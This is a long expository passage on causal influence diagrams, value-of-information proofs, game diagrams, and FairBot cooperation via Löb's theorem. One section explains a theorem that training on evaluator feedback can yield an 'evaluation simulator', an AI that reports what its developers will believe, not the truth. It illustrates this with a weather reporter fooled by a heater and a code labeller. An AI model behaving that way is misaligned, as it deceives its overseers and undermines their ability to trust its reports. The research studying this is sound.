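Most of the work is in handling paths that cross or merge. The path from the hidden coin to the reward may cross the path from the guess, or the paths leading down from two colliders may merge. Everitt and colleagues reroute the paths at each crossing. When two collider paths merge, the meeting point becomes a new collider that replaces the old ones. This reduces the number of colliders each time, so the rerouting must end. They then check the cases in which two of the named nodes are the same. The argument is fiddly but fairly short, and a patient undergraduate could check it.

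### Several decisions and a forgetful agent

An analyst who treats a whole policy as one decision cannot ask what an observation is worth at a particular step. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gave the first complete test for diagrams with several decisions. The test applies only to *soluble* diagrams, in which the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed for earlier ones.

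*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) includes a savings problem that meets this condition. A consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods. In the second period, the best choice is to spend everything left, whatever rule the consumer followed in the first.

As an example of a diagram that fails the condition, suppose an agent sees the result of a coin flip on Monday and writes 0 or 1 on a note. On Tuesday, having forgotten the result, it reads the note and must name the side that came up. The best way to read the note depends on the code it used on Monday, because a 1 could mean heads or tails. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) study this diagram, without the coin example, in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*.

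An analyst can use d-separation to check whether a diagram is soluble. The analyst gives Monday's decision an extra parent that stands for its rule, then checks whether Tuesday's decision and observations d-separate that parent from the reward. The path rule → note ← coin → reward is open because the note is a collider that the agent knows, so the diagram is insoluble. A diagram in which the agent never forgets an observation or a decision is always soluble, but some diagrams with forgetting are soluble too.

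In a soluble diagram, the test for value of information is to delete useless links into decisions, one at a time, until none remain. Suppose Mr Jones sees a coin land in the morning and then decides whether to water the lawn. In the evening he remembers what he did, sees a photograph of the coin and decides whether to water again. Only the two waterings affect the grass. The arrows are:

- coin → morning decision
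- coin → photograph
- photograph → evening decision
- morning decision → evening decision
- morning decision → grass
- evening decision → grass

The coin is useless to Mr Jones in the morning, but the analyst has to delete another arrow before the path rules show this. At first, the path coin → photograph → evening decision → grass is open, because in the morning he doesn't yet know the photograph or the evening decision. The coin could therefore help him predict his own later behaviour. In the evening, however, the photograph is useless, because its two paths to the grass run through the morning and evening decisions, and he knows both. The analyst therefore deletes the arrow from the photograph to the evening decision. This leaves the coin with no open path to the grass, so the analyst deletes its arrow to the morning decision as well.

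Nilsson and Lauritzen, who devised this procedure in 2000, proved that the final diagram is the same whatever order the analyst works in, and that no deleted link could have had any value. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse, that if a link from a chance node to a decision survives, some choice of numbers makes that observation valuable.

The restriction to chance nodes is necessary. The arrow from Mr Jones's morning decision to his evening decision survives the test because the morning decision affects the grass directly. But remembering the morning decision has no value to him, since he could plan in advance to water every morning and never in the evening. Van Merwijk and colleagues use a diagram of this shape to show that the test is incomplete for remembered decisions, and they leave such links out of their theorem.

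The test remains easy to use. Van Merwijk and colleagues added it to PyCID, so the library's limit of one decision does not apply to value of information. They also applied it to a system that acts repeatedly and receives a suggestion from a human before each action. No link is deletable, so each suggestion can be valuable. This fits an earlier claim that such a system can learn what people want from the orders they give.

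### Two envelopes

The one-decision recipe can fail when a second decision can do the first one's task. Suppose the first decision sees a coin and sends a bit to the second decision, which also sees the coin and gives the final answer. The second decision also sees a clue that depends on the bit and on a hidden variable that affects the reward. No link in this diagram is deletable, because the bit can help the second decision interpret the clue. But the one-decision recipe for the coin doesn't use the clue or the hidden variable. It gives a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the coin, so the first decision can send 0 every time and the second can copy the coin. The coin therefore has no value for the first decision in that model, even though the diagram passes the test.

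Van Merwijk and colleagues solve the problem by giving the second decision a task of its own. Their model can be pictured with two envelopes, numbered 0 and 1, each holding a random bit. These two bits are the hidden variable. At the first decision, the agent chooses which envelope to open, and the clue is the bit inside. At the second decision, the agent sees the coin, the open envelope's number and its bit, and must state an envelope number and the bit in that envelope. The agent earns 1 if the stated bit is correct, and another 1 if the stated number matches the coin.

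If the agent sees the coin when making its first decision, it opens the envelope with the coin's number. In its second decision, it reports that number and the bit, and earns 2. If the agent does not see the coin when making its first decision, it opens the wrong envelope half the time. It can then report the open envelope and earn 1, or name the closed one and guess its contents, which earns 1.5 on average. The best possible average is (2 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.75, so seeing the coin at the first decision raises the agent's average earnings by 0.25.

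The second task works because the agent can be sure of only one bit, the one in the envelope it opened. It can be certain of full marks only if its second decision faithfully passes on the choice made in the first.

### Trees of systems and folded diagrams

A general diagram may contain many decisions, and the path from one may run through several others. Van Merwijk and colleagues call the collection of paths that makes one observation valuable to one decision a *system*. A system has a path linking the observation to the utility, a path from the decision to the utility, and a path from each collider to the decision. The envelope example has two systems, one for the coin at the first decision and one for the contents of the envelope at the second. The second system exists because the first one's paths run through the second decision.

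If the second system's paths run through a third decision, that decision needs a system too. The analyst keeps adding systems until every decision on every path has a task, which produces a *tree of systems* with the original observation at its root. The process ends because each added decision is downstream of the one before it. The proof then works backwards from the last decision, where the agent must perform its task to get the maximum score. Given that it does, it must also perform the task at the previous decision, and so on back to the root, where it can't succeed without the observation in question.

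This argument treats the systems as separate, but in a real diagram one node may lie on several paths and have several roles. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore build a larger diagram with one copy of the node for each role, prove the result there, and then merge the copies into a single node whose value is a list of the copies' values.

A *homomorphism of influence diagrams* is a map from the nodes of the larger diagram to the nodes of the original that makes the folding safe. It has to meet four conditions:

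1. Chance, decision and utility nodes keep their types.
2. If an arrow joins two nodes in the larger diagram, then an arrow in the same direction joins their images in the original, unless they fold into the same node.
3. If a decision in the original sees a variable, every copy of that decision sees every copy of that variable.
4. Two decisions may fold into one only if an arrow joins them.

The last two conditions ensure that decisions have the same information before and after folding. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that if an observation is valuable in the larger diagram, its image is valuable in the original. They can then copy nodes and remove unneeded arrows until the tree has the structure the backward argument needs.

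The idea can be explained in a few paragraphs, but the proof is much longer. The main text has 21 numbered definitions and results, and the appendices, which take up roughly two-thirds of the paper, add 11 definitions and 18 lemmas. Each transformation needs one lemma to show that it preserves the tree and another to show that the new diagram has the desired property and keeps those already established. The proof is also harder to check because of small errors, such as a summary of the procedure that cites the lemmas on copying and pruning by the wrong numbers.

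Even this long argument covers only one of the four incentives. For diagrams with several decisions, Van Merwijk and colleagues left response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives to future work.

### When earlier decisions can smuggle information

Insoluble diagrams are harder still. In the example of Monday's note, the agent earns 1 if it can read the note and 0.5 if it can't. The remembered decision is valuable here because the note can carry information about a coin that the agent has forgotten. Mr Jones's memory of his morning watering had no value because he could have planned the watering in advance.

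Lee and Bareinboim published a more powerful test in 2020 that correctly rules out Mr Jones's memory. It has several conditions, and an observation that meets them all has no value. Carey and colleagues investigate whether all these conditions are necessary, and prove that one of them is in a large class of diagrams. That condition is, roughly, that the outcome doesn't depend on which rules the decisions follow, once we know the decisions, their other observations and anything that these determine. If every decision can affect the outcome, every observation passes the one-decision test, and this condition fails for every observation, then each observation is valuable in some model.

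The main difficulty in the proof is that an earlier decision may pass the answer to a later one. This happens if we change the hidden-coin example so that the final decision observes Z but not W, and add an earlier decision that observes both and can send one bit to the final decision. Z and W together determine V, so the earlier decision can send V, and the final decision no longer needs Z.

Carey and colleagues respond by hiding more information than the earlier decision can send. They replace the hidden coin with two random bits, in positions 0 and 1, and let W give the bit in position Z. The final decision must state a position and the bit in it. If the final decision observes Z, the earlier decision can send W and the agent always earns 1. Without Z, the final decision receives only one bit, which can't convey both the position and its contents, so the agent earns at most 0.75 on average.

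On a path with more colliders, each string of bits picks out a position in the next string. A string of n bits can name 2ⁿ positions, so the next string has 2ⁿ bits. Starting from a single bit, the next four strings have 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 bits. Nobody would build such a system, but a completeness proof needs only one model for each diagram, and that model doesn't have to be realistic.

Carey and colleagues could not extend the method to the remaining conditions. In one of their examples, they conceal Z by adding noise to a variable that would otherwise reveal it. The agent can earn 10.99 on average if it observes Z at the final decision, and at most 10.95 if it doesn't, so Z is valuable. They then add two more decisions, at which the agent is supposed to copy a value along a path. At the first, it can instead combine the value with Z by exclusive-or, and at the second it can undo the change.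 At the final decision, it observes both versions and compares them to recover Z. The agent now earns the maximum of 11 without observing Z directly, so observing Z adds nothing in this model. Z might still be valuable in another model of the same diagram.

In 2024 it was therefore not known whether Lee and Bareinboim's test is complete. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), includes this work and describes the result as a step toward a complete criterion.

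### A path rule for games

Path rules can also show which decisions depend on each other when several agents have different goals. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed influence diagrams for games. These diagrams assign each decision and utility to a player. According to Benthall and Lujan, they can compactly represent games that would be too large to write out as a tree of moves.

Koller and Milch's *s-reachability* criterion identifies when a player needs to know the rule behind another decision to choose well. It works like the check for solubility. The analyst gives the other decision an extra parent that stands for its rule. The other decision is s-reachable from the player's decision if, given the player's decision and what the player sees, an open path leads from this parent to a utility that the player cares about and can still affect.

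Suppose two players secretly choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The path from the second player's rule, through the second player's choice, to the first player's utility is open because the first player doesn't know that choice. So the second player's decision is s-reachable from the first player's. The reverse is true by the same reasoning, so neither player can find the best rule without considering the other's.

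If the second player sees the first player's choice, that choice blocks the path from the first player's rule. The second player does best by picking the opposite side, whatever rule the first player follows. The analyst can therefore solve the second player's decision first and use the answer to solve the first player's.

In the secret version there is no such order, and the diagram does not determine what the players will do. To work that out, the analyst needs an equilibrium concept, usually the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium, because the losing player would always want to switch. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probability. Benthall and Lujan note that Koller and Milch's diagrams let an analyst split a game into smaller games and find equilibria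 more efficiently. But anyone using s-reachability to predict behaviour has to learn some game theory as well as the path rule.

### Elementary steps in long proofs

The completeness proofs for incentives don't require a graduate course. They use coin flips, bit strings, exclusive-or, paths and induction. The most specialised tool is probably the *do-calculus*, a set of rules for deciding when observing a variable has the same effect as setting it, and van Merwijk and colleagues use it only for a short calculation at the end.

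The proof is difficult because a reader has to keep track of many things at once. Paths cross, a node can have several roles, later decisions can substitute for earlier ones, and the proof must cover every combination. More background knowledge would not help much. Modest prerequisites do not prevent mistakes either, since the gap in the 1999 proof came from confusing dependence with usefulness, two ideas that appear in introductory courses.

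Readers need very little preparation to understand the open question about insoluble diagrams. Carey and colleagues proved part of the result, but they concluded that proving the rest seems to need new insights.

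## A theorem about honest AI that cannot be read from paths

Some recent work uses the same diagrams but proves results that no path test could establish. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens, June 2026) addresses a problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed in its first technical report in 2021, which is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows when people can't check the answer. Friedl and colleagues define the problem using CIDs, then prove that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee an honest system.

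### A weather reporter whose developers can't see the sky

One of their examples is an AI weather reporter, which should tell its developers whether the sun is shining. Suppose (the instruments are invented) that the reporter sees a satellite image, while the developers have only a thermometer. They take a warm reading to mean sun and a cold one to mean cloud, and they reward the reporter with 1 if its answer agrees with this verdict and 0 if not. The arrows are:

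- sunshine → satellite image
- sunshine → thermometer
- satellite image → answer
- thermometer → verdict
- verdict → reward
- answer → reward

The developers observe the thermometer, their own verdict, the answer and the reward. The sunshine and the satellite image are *latent*, meaning hidden from the developers.

No arrow can run directly from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have to calculate the reward. If there were one, they would need to know whether the sun was shining before they could score the answer, and then they would have no reason to ask. Sunshine can affect the reward only through something they observe, which here is the thermometer. The missing arrow therefore represents a limit on what people can reward, whereas a missing arrow in the lawn diagram represented an assumption about the garden.

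### Agents that choose policies

Friedl and colleagues define an *agent* as a function that takes a change in the environment and returns a policy. The change is an intervention, which here can give a variable new probabilities as well as fix its value. If Mr Jones learns that the forecasters have started reversing every forecast, he will change his policy and water when they forecast rain, but he will still be the same agent.

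An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of environments if it returns an optimal policy for each of them. A *training strategy* consists of a reward, a sampling procedure, and an algorithm. The developers choose the reward, which depends only on variables they observe. The sampling procedure decides which environments and policies to try, and records the observed variables and the reward. The algorithm uses these records to turn an initial agent into a trained one.

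Defining honesty requires two diagrams, one for the true environment and one for the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the variable's actual value, and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent's model rates most probable, given what the agent has observed. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees who rely on their linesmen to call offside. A referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes pass on a wrong call, which is honest but not truthful. Another referee, whose linesmen are always right, believes they have been bribed and overrules a correct call. This decision is also honest but not truthful, even though the referee had all the information needed to get it right.

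Both diagrams must contain the same variables. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, so this assumption removes much of the original problem. The assumption makes an impossibility result stronger, since honesty cannot be guaranteed even when the AI and its developers share all their concepts. A positive result proved under the same assumption is less useful, because it may not hold when their concepts differ.

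If an agent's observations always determine the true answer, and the agent is capable enough, then its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that the errors in a capable agent's model shrink in proportion to its *regret*, the expected utility it loses compared with an optimal policy. The true model assigns the right answer a probability of 1, so once the agent's error is below 1/2, its own model assigns that answer a probability above 1/2, and its best guess is correct. Developers who can check the answers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers.

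### Two reporters with the same training record

The impossibility theorem covers answers that the developers can't check directly. It has four conditions:

1. The reward is for agreeing with an evaluator's best guess about the truth.
2. That guess is correct in every training environment.
3. It is wrong in at least one environment outside training.
4. The strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

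Under these conditions, the strategy may produce an *evaluation simulator* instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator will believe. ARC called its version the "human simulator", but Friedl and colleagues use a broader name because the evaluator doesn't have to be a person.

In the weather example, suppose the thermometer is warm on every sunny training day and cold on every cloudy one. Later, someone puts a heater next to it. An agent's input includes the change in its environment, so both reporters have information about the heater, but the developers don't.

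| Situation | Thermometer | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator | Reward (honest, simulator) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, sunny | warm | "sun" | "sun" | 1, 1 |
| Training, cloudy | cold | "cloud" | "cloud" | 1, 1 |
| Heater, cloudy | warm | "cloud" | "sun" | 0, 1 |

The proof generalises the table. It compares a utility that rewards the true answer with one that rewards matching the verdict. When the verdict is always right in training, the two utilities have the same optimal policies in every training environment. An agent that is optimal for the verdict-matching utility in every environment is therefore also optimal for the truth-telling utility in training. It counts as robustly capable under either utility, and an indifferent strategy may produce it, but it gives false answers in the environment with the heater.

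More feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because the honest reporter and the simulator get the same rewards in training. Friedl and colleagues give another example, an AI that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer might label every training example accurately and still miss subtle flaws in code written to deceive. An AI that has learned to predict the engineer's labels would miss them too.

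Mistakes in training can make things worse. A companion theorem states that if the evaluator errs in a way the agent can predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the heater had run every Tuesday during training, the reporter with the highest reward would have announced sun every Tuesday. Random errors are less harmful. If the thermometer is wrong on a random 10% of days, telling the truth gets an average reward of 0.9, and no other policy does better.

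The theorem depends heavily on the indifference condition. In their summary, Friedl and colleagues say that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But an algorithm that uses only behaviour might still favour honest reporters, perhaps because "say what is there" is a simpler rule to learn than "say what they will think". The theorem assumes there is no known preference of this kind and gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong, so it is best read as a result about what developers can be sure of. One proposal that received an honourable mention in ARC's *ELK prize results* tries to favour honest reporters by rewarding sensitivity to what is actually happening, such as whether a diamond is safe or a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both cases because the camera shows the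 same picture.

### What the arrows contribute

The path tests apply to the weather diagram. The satellite image is requisite because the path satellite image ← sunshine → thermometer → verdict → reward is open. Sunshine therefore admits a response incentive through the image. But in training this holds for both the honest reporter and the simulator, so it can't tell them apart.

The tests can also give an analyst good reason to worry about the reward. If the reporter could see the thermometer, that observation would block the path from sunshine to the verdict. Sunshine would then no longer admit value of information, meaning the reporter would gain nothing by looking at the sky.

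The graphical tests cannot establish the theorem, because they identify what would maximise the utility node that the analyst drew, while the theorem is about training that leaves open which utility the agent has adopted. Stating the theorem requires comparing two agents across a family of environments, and neither the agents nor the family appears as a node in the diagram. The diagram's missing arrow explains why developers must use a substitute for the truth, but the proof also has to show that the substitute and the truth select the same policies in training and different ones elsewhere.

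Some newer work in this field still uses path tests. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of these researchers, lists graphical criteria among the results of a 2023 paper on AI deception. But the theorem that Friedl and colleagues rely on for their encouraging result is not a path test either.

### Recovering a causal model from behaviour

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Everitt's slides on the result give the example of a medical assistant trained on data from people who take painkillers when they feel ill. The assistant then meets a patient who always takes painkillers for recurring headaches. The association between painkillers and illness doesn't hold for this patient, so to advise them well, the assistant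 has to know how illness, painkillers and symptoms affect one another.

The proof recovers the model from the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose Mr Jones no longer reads the forecast, and an observer knows his scoring rule but not the chance of sun, which is 60%. The observer tells him that a machine will leave the weather alone with probability *q* and otherwise force it to rain. Watering then scores 0.6*q* on average, and not watering scores 1 − 0.6*q*. As *q* rises, he switches from not watering to watering at *q* = 5/6, where the two scores are equal. For an unknown chance of sun *p*, the switch comes at *q* = 1/(2*p*), so an observer who sees him switch at 5/6 can calculate that *p* is 60%.

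The observer can then learn about causes by repeating the exercise while forcing another variable. If forcing air pressure to be high moves the switching point to 5/8, the chance of sun has risen to 80%, so air pressure influences the weather. Forcing the published forecast to "sun" leaves the switching point at 5/6, so the forecast doesn't influence the weather. The full proof works backwards from the utility along each path, using the probabilities already found to calculate the next.

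The theorem covers *unmediated* tasks, in which the agent's decision affects its utility directly and not by changing the environment. It also requires that no single policy be optimal in every environment. Even then, it holds only for almost all diagrams with their numbers filled in. One exception is a diagram where a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average, so the agent has no reason to react to it. Such exceptions require an exact coincidence among the numbers, and the proof shows that they have zero volume in the space of possible numbers. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to that shortfall, called regret, when the regret is small.

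Two posts by an outside reader show what checking this involves. *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* goes through the argument line by line and finds three further assumptions that seem implicit in the approximate case. One is that a slightly imperfect agent switches decisions at nearly the same points as a perfect one, but it might instead waver in some complicated way. The other post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents learn about changes through their senses rather than receiving them as inputs. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting without being told about a change is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must have learned the model too.

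The same post makes a more serious objection, that the theorem describes the agent's behaviour and not its internals. An observer can reconstruct a causal model by questioning the agent, but the agent may not store or consult one. This matters for honesty because Friedl and colleagues define it in terms of the agent's beliefs.

The observer must also know what the agent wants. If Mr Jones secretly scored 2 for watering on a sunny day, a switch at 5/6 would mean that he thought the chance of sun was 40%. With the two weather reporters, the observer doesn't know what the agent wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its behaviour alone.

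Other researchers have relaxed some of the conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory.

### What a reader needs besides path rules

To follow the impossibility theorem, a reader must be comfortable with functions that output policies and keep the true model separate from the believed one. The order of "every" and "some" also matters, since the evaluator must be right in every training environment and wrong in some other. None of this is advanced, and the proof is shorter than those for the path tests with several decisions. It also does not depend on the result about causal models.

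The encouraging theorem about honesty does depend on that result, as does its companion about predictable mistakes. Checking them requires error bounds, induction along paths and the fact that the solutions of a non-trivial polynomial equation have zero volume. Richens and Everitt cite a 1973 paper for this last fact, which a reader can accept without studying measure theory, a graduate-level subject.

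Applying the impossibility theorem to a real system is harder than checking its proof. A developer would have to judge whether the evaluator could ever be wrong outside training, and whether the training algorithm reliably favors some agents over others that score equally well. The developer can't answer either question by giving PyCID a list of arrows. The second depends on how the algorithm searches for a policy, so answering it requires knowledge of machine learning and perhaps experiments.

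## Logic-based agent foundations: programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

The best-known example in logic-based agent foundations is a pair of programs that play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. Suppose each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whichever move the other program makes, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. If both programs defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have gotten if both had cooperated.

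A program that can read its opponent's source code can limit its cooperation to opponents that will cooperate back. The simplest method is to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. This works, but *Modal combat*, an online introduction to the subject, points out that adding a comment to one copy ends the cooperation. Another method is to run the opponent's code and see what it does, but if both programs try this, each simulation contains another simulation and neither program finishes.

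Barasz and colleagues avoid both problems with a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof instead of running a simulation. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as everything FairBot can prove is true, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each one's choice depends on the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, and the circular dependence is awkward to draw in a diagram without cycles.

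### Löb's theorem and a five-line proof

A *formal proof* is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. FairBot uses the axioms of *Peano arithmetic*, a standard theory of the whole numbers. Logicians can encode statements, programs and proofs as numbers, so statements in Peano arithmetic can be about proofs in Peano arithmetic. The symbol □P stands for the arithmetical statement that P has a proof in Peano arithmetic.

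Since anything provable ought to be true, we might expect Peano arithmetic to prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") for every statement P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only for statements it can already prove:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

For example, let P be the false statement 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic proved □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that implication. The implication is equivalent to the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so this result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

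Löb's theorem usually sounds like bad news about what a system can know, but two FairBots can make good use of it. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. The proof has five lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each FairBot cooperates if the other's cooperation is provable, and Peano arithmetic can establish this from their code.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
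3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof of both statements can extract a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P.

Peano arithmetic therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates in turn. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved it in an unpublished draft.

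The outcome depends on which proof the programs search for. Suppose we reverse the rule, so that each program defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. The same five-line proof then shows that both defect.

The proof depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. They also cooperate if they search for proofs in different formal systems, provided those systems have enough in common to support the argument.

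Anyone who accepts Löb's theorem can reuse this argument by following the same steps. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) does so in an appendix, taking a few lines to derive □P → P from FairBot's definition and then mutual cooperation from that.

### Working out a match in a table

Another method finds the result of a match between *modal agents* without looking for a proof. Modal agents are programs whose choices depend only on whether certain statements about how programs play are provable. FairBot is one, and so are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects.

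The method is to evaluate the programs' rules at a series of levels, numbered from 0:

- □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level.
- Each program's choice at a level follows from which □ statements are true there.
- The actual result of the match is the choice that each program eventually settles on.

Level 0 has no levels below it, so every □ statement is true there. It represents the case in which arithmetic is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory can prove everything, including its own consistency, as the course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* mention. The table below gives FairBot's choices against a copy of itself and against DefectBot.

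| Level | Is the other FairBot's cooperation provable? | FairBot's choice | Is DefectBot's cooperation provable? | FairBot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | yes | cooperate | yes | cooperate |
| 1 | yes | cooperate | no | defect |
| 2 | yes | cooperate | no | defect |
| 3 | yes | cooperate | no | defect |

When FairBot plays itself, it cooperates at level 0, so its cooperation counts as provable at level 1. It therefore cooperates at level 1 too, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. DefectBot defects at level 0, so its cooperation does not count as provable from level 1 onwards, and FairBot defects against it at those levels.

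The user also needs to know when to stop. As the levels rise, a □ statement can change from true to false but not back, because the level that made it false is below all later ones. If no □ statement changes between one level and the next, nothing will change after that. A match whose rules contain five □ statements, including any nested inside others, must therefore settle by level 5. According to Soares's guide, a computer can find the result in quadratic time, so doubling the size of the problem roughly quadruples the work.

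The table also shows that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, when it could safely defect and earn 3. Barasz and colleagues fix this weakness with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

For the second proof, PrudentBot uses a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The next table shows what happens with and without this axiom.

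| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against itself | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot without the axiom, against itself | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |

The last row follows from incompleteness. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists would require proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Without the extra axiom, neither copy can prove that the other would defect against DefectBot, so both fail the second test.

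A user can fill in these rows without having heard of the incompleteness theorem, but a designer of PrudentBot who didn't know it would probably have used the same system for both proofs and been puzzled by the result.

The method does not apply to the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because that program responds to the text of its opponent's code. It also can't handle rules about all programs at once, such as "cooperate with any opponent that nobody can exploit".

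### What it takes to check the proof

The proof of Löb's theorem is short given two facts about Peano arithmetic. For any sentence P, there is a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Peano arithmetic can also verify its own proofs, which means that if S is provable, so is □S, the sentence "S is provable".

Assume that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, and suppose that S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" has a proof, because S is equivalent to that statement. By the second fact, the statement that S is provable also has a proof. Together, these give a proof of P, so P is true by the assumption. This shows that if S is provable, then P, which is equivalent to S, so we have proved S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

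Most of the work is proving the two facts. To prove the second, a reader has to learn *arithmetization*, which means encoding formulas and proofs as numbers, defining "this number encodes a proof of that formula" in arithmetical terms, and checking that Peano arithmetic can prove the basic properties of that definition. The first fact is a case of the *diagonal lemma*, which produces sentences that refer to themselves. FairBot also depends on this lemma because its rule mentions its own code.

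The table method needs further theorems from *provability logic*, the logic of the □ symbol. One of them guarantees that a circular pair of rules, such as "A if and only if □B" and "B if and only if □A", has exactly one solution. Barasz and colleagues cite these theorems from an introduction by Per Lindström instead of proving them.

Estimates of how much study this takes vary with the purpose. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a primer on Löb's theorem by Patrick LaVictoire for readers who have written proofs and computer programs but know no logic beyond the usual operators. Soares's guide lists much more reading, including 18 chapters of a textbook on computability and logic and five on provability logic, with another four "if enthusiastic". It is for people who want to do research at MIRI, and it also covers subjects that aren't needed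 to understand FairBot.

The guide has changed little since 2015, and a note added in March 2019 recommends that newcomers read *Embedded Agency* (2019) first. Its list is therefore a poor indication of the field's current work, but the logic behind FairBot has not changed, so the list still gives a reasonable estimate of what a thorough check requires, which is about a second course in logic. By comparison, the completeness proof for incentives with one decision relies on coin flips and exclusive-or, and a reader can start on it right away.

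### New results about provers

Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs. A practical FairBot would stop after checking every proof up to some length, so showing that it cooperates would require a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Barasz and colleagues say such versions are well known among logicians, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) still needed a new result in provability logic to establish cooperation between limited programs. Andrew Critch's later version appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, so extending the theory in this case was research-level mathematics.

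A program called WaitFairBot defects at the first few levels of the table, just as DefectBot does, and then behaves like FairBot. If the wait is long enough, a modal agent that defects against DefectBot will have settled into defecting by the time WaitFairBot starts behaving like FairBot. The idea is easy to see from the table, but Barasz and colleagues left out the full proof because it "ballooned" the section. A footnote gives a sketch for the reader to complete.

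Some extensions are easier. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers a game with a winner and a loser and shows that it has no Nash equilibrium when the players choose modal agents. For any finite set of agents that one player might use, the other has an agent that beats them all. Even a player who picks at random from infinitely many agents puts almost all the probability on some finite set, so the opponent can win almost every time. Either player can do this, so no pair of strategies is stable. The proof uses the fact that every agent's choices in the table eventually settle.

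### Payor's lemma

In 2023 a shorter route to cooperation appeared, based on a lemma by James Payor. If Peano arithmetic proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates" and reads □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group can prove it will cooperate, it does. Each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. The proof of the lemma has six lines:

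1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, then it is true whether or not it is provable.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If x is provable, then by line 1 so is □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption, which comes from the members' code.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 has just been proved, so it is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 5 and 3.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves cooperation without using the self-referential sentence S or the fact that Peano arithmetic can verify its own proofs. It counts about six lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for one that proves Löb's theorem first.

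The saving comes partly from changing the programs. FairBot's code gives □x → x, which is not enough for the lemma, so the members of Critch's group have to follow a more complicated rule. Proving that the new programs are safe still requires Löb's theorem. A member cooperates when it finds a proof of □x → x, and we need the theorem to conclude from this that x is true and the others will cooperate too.

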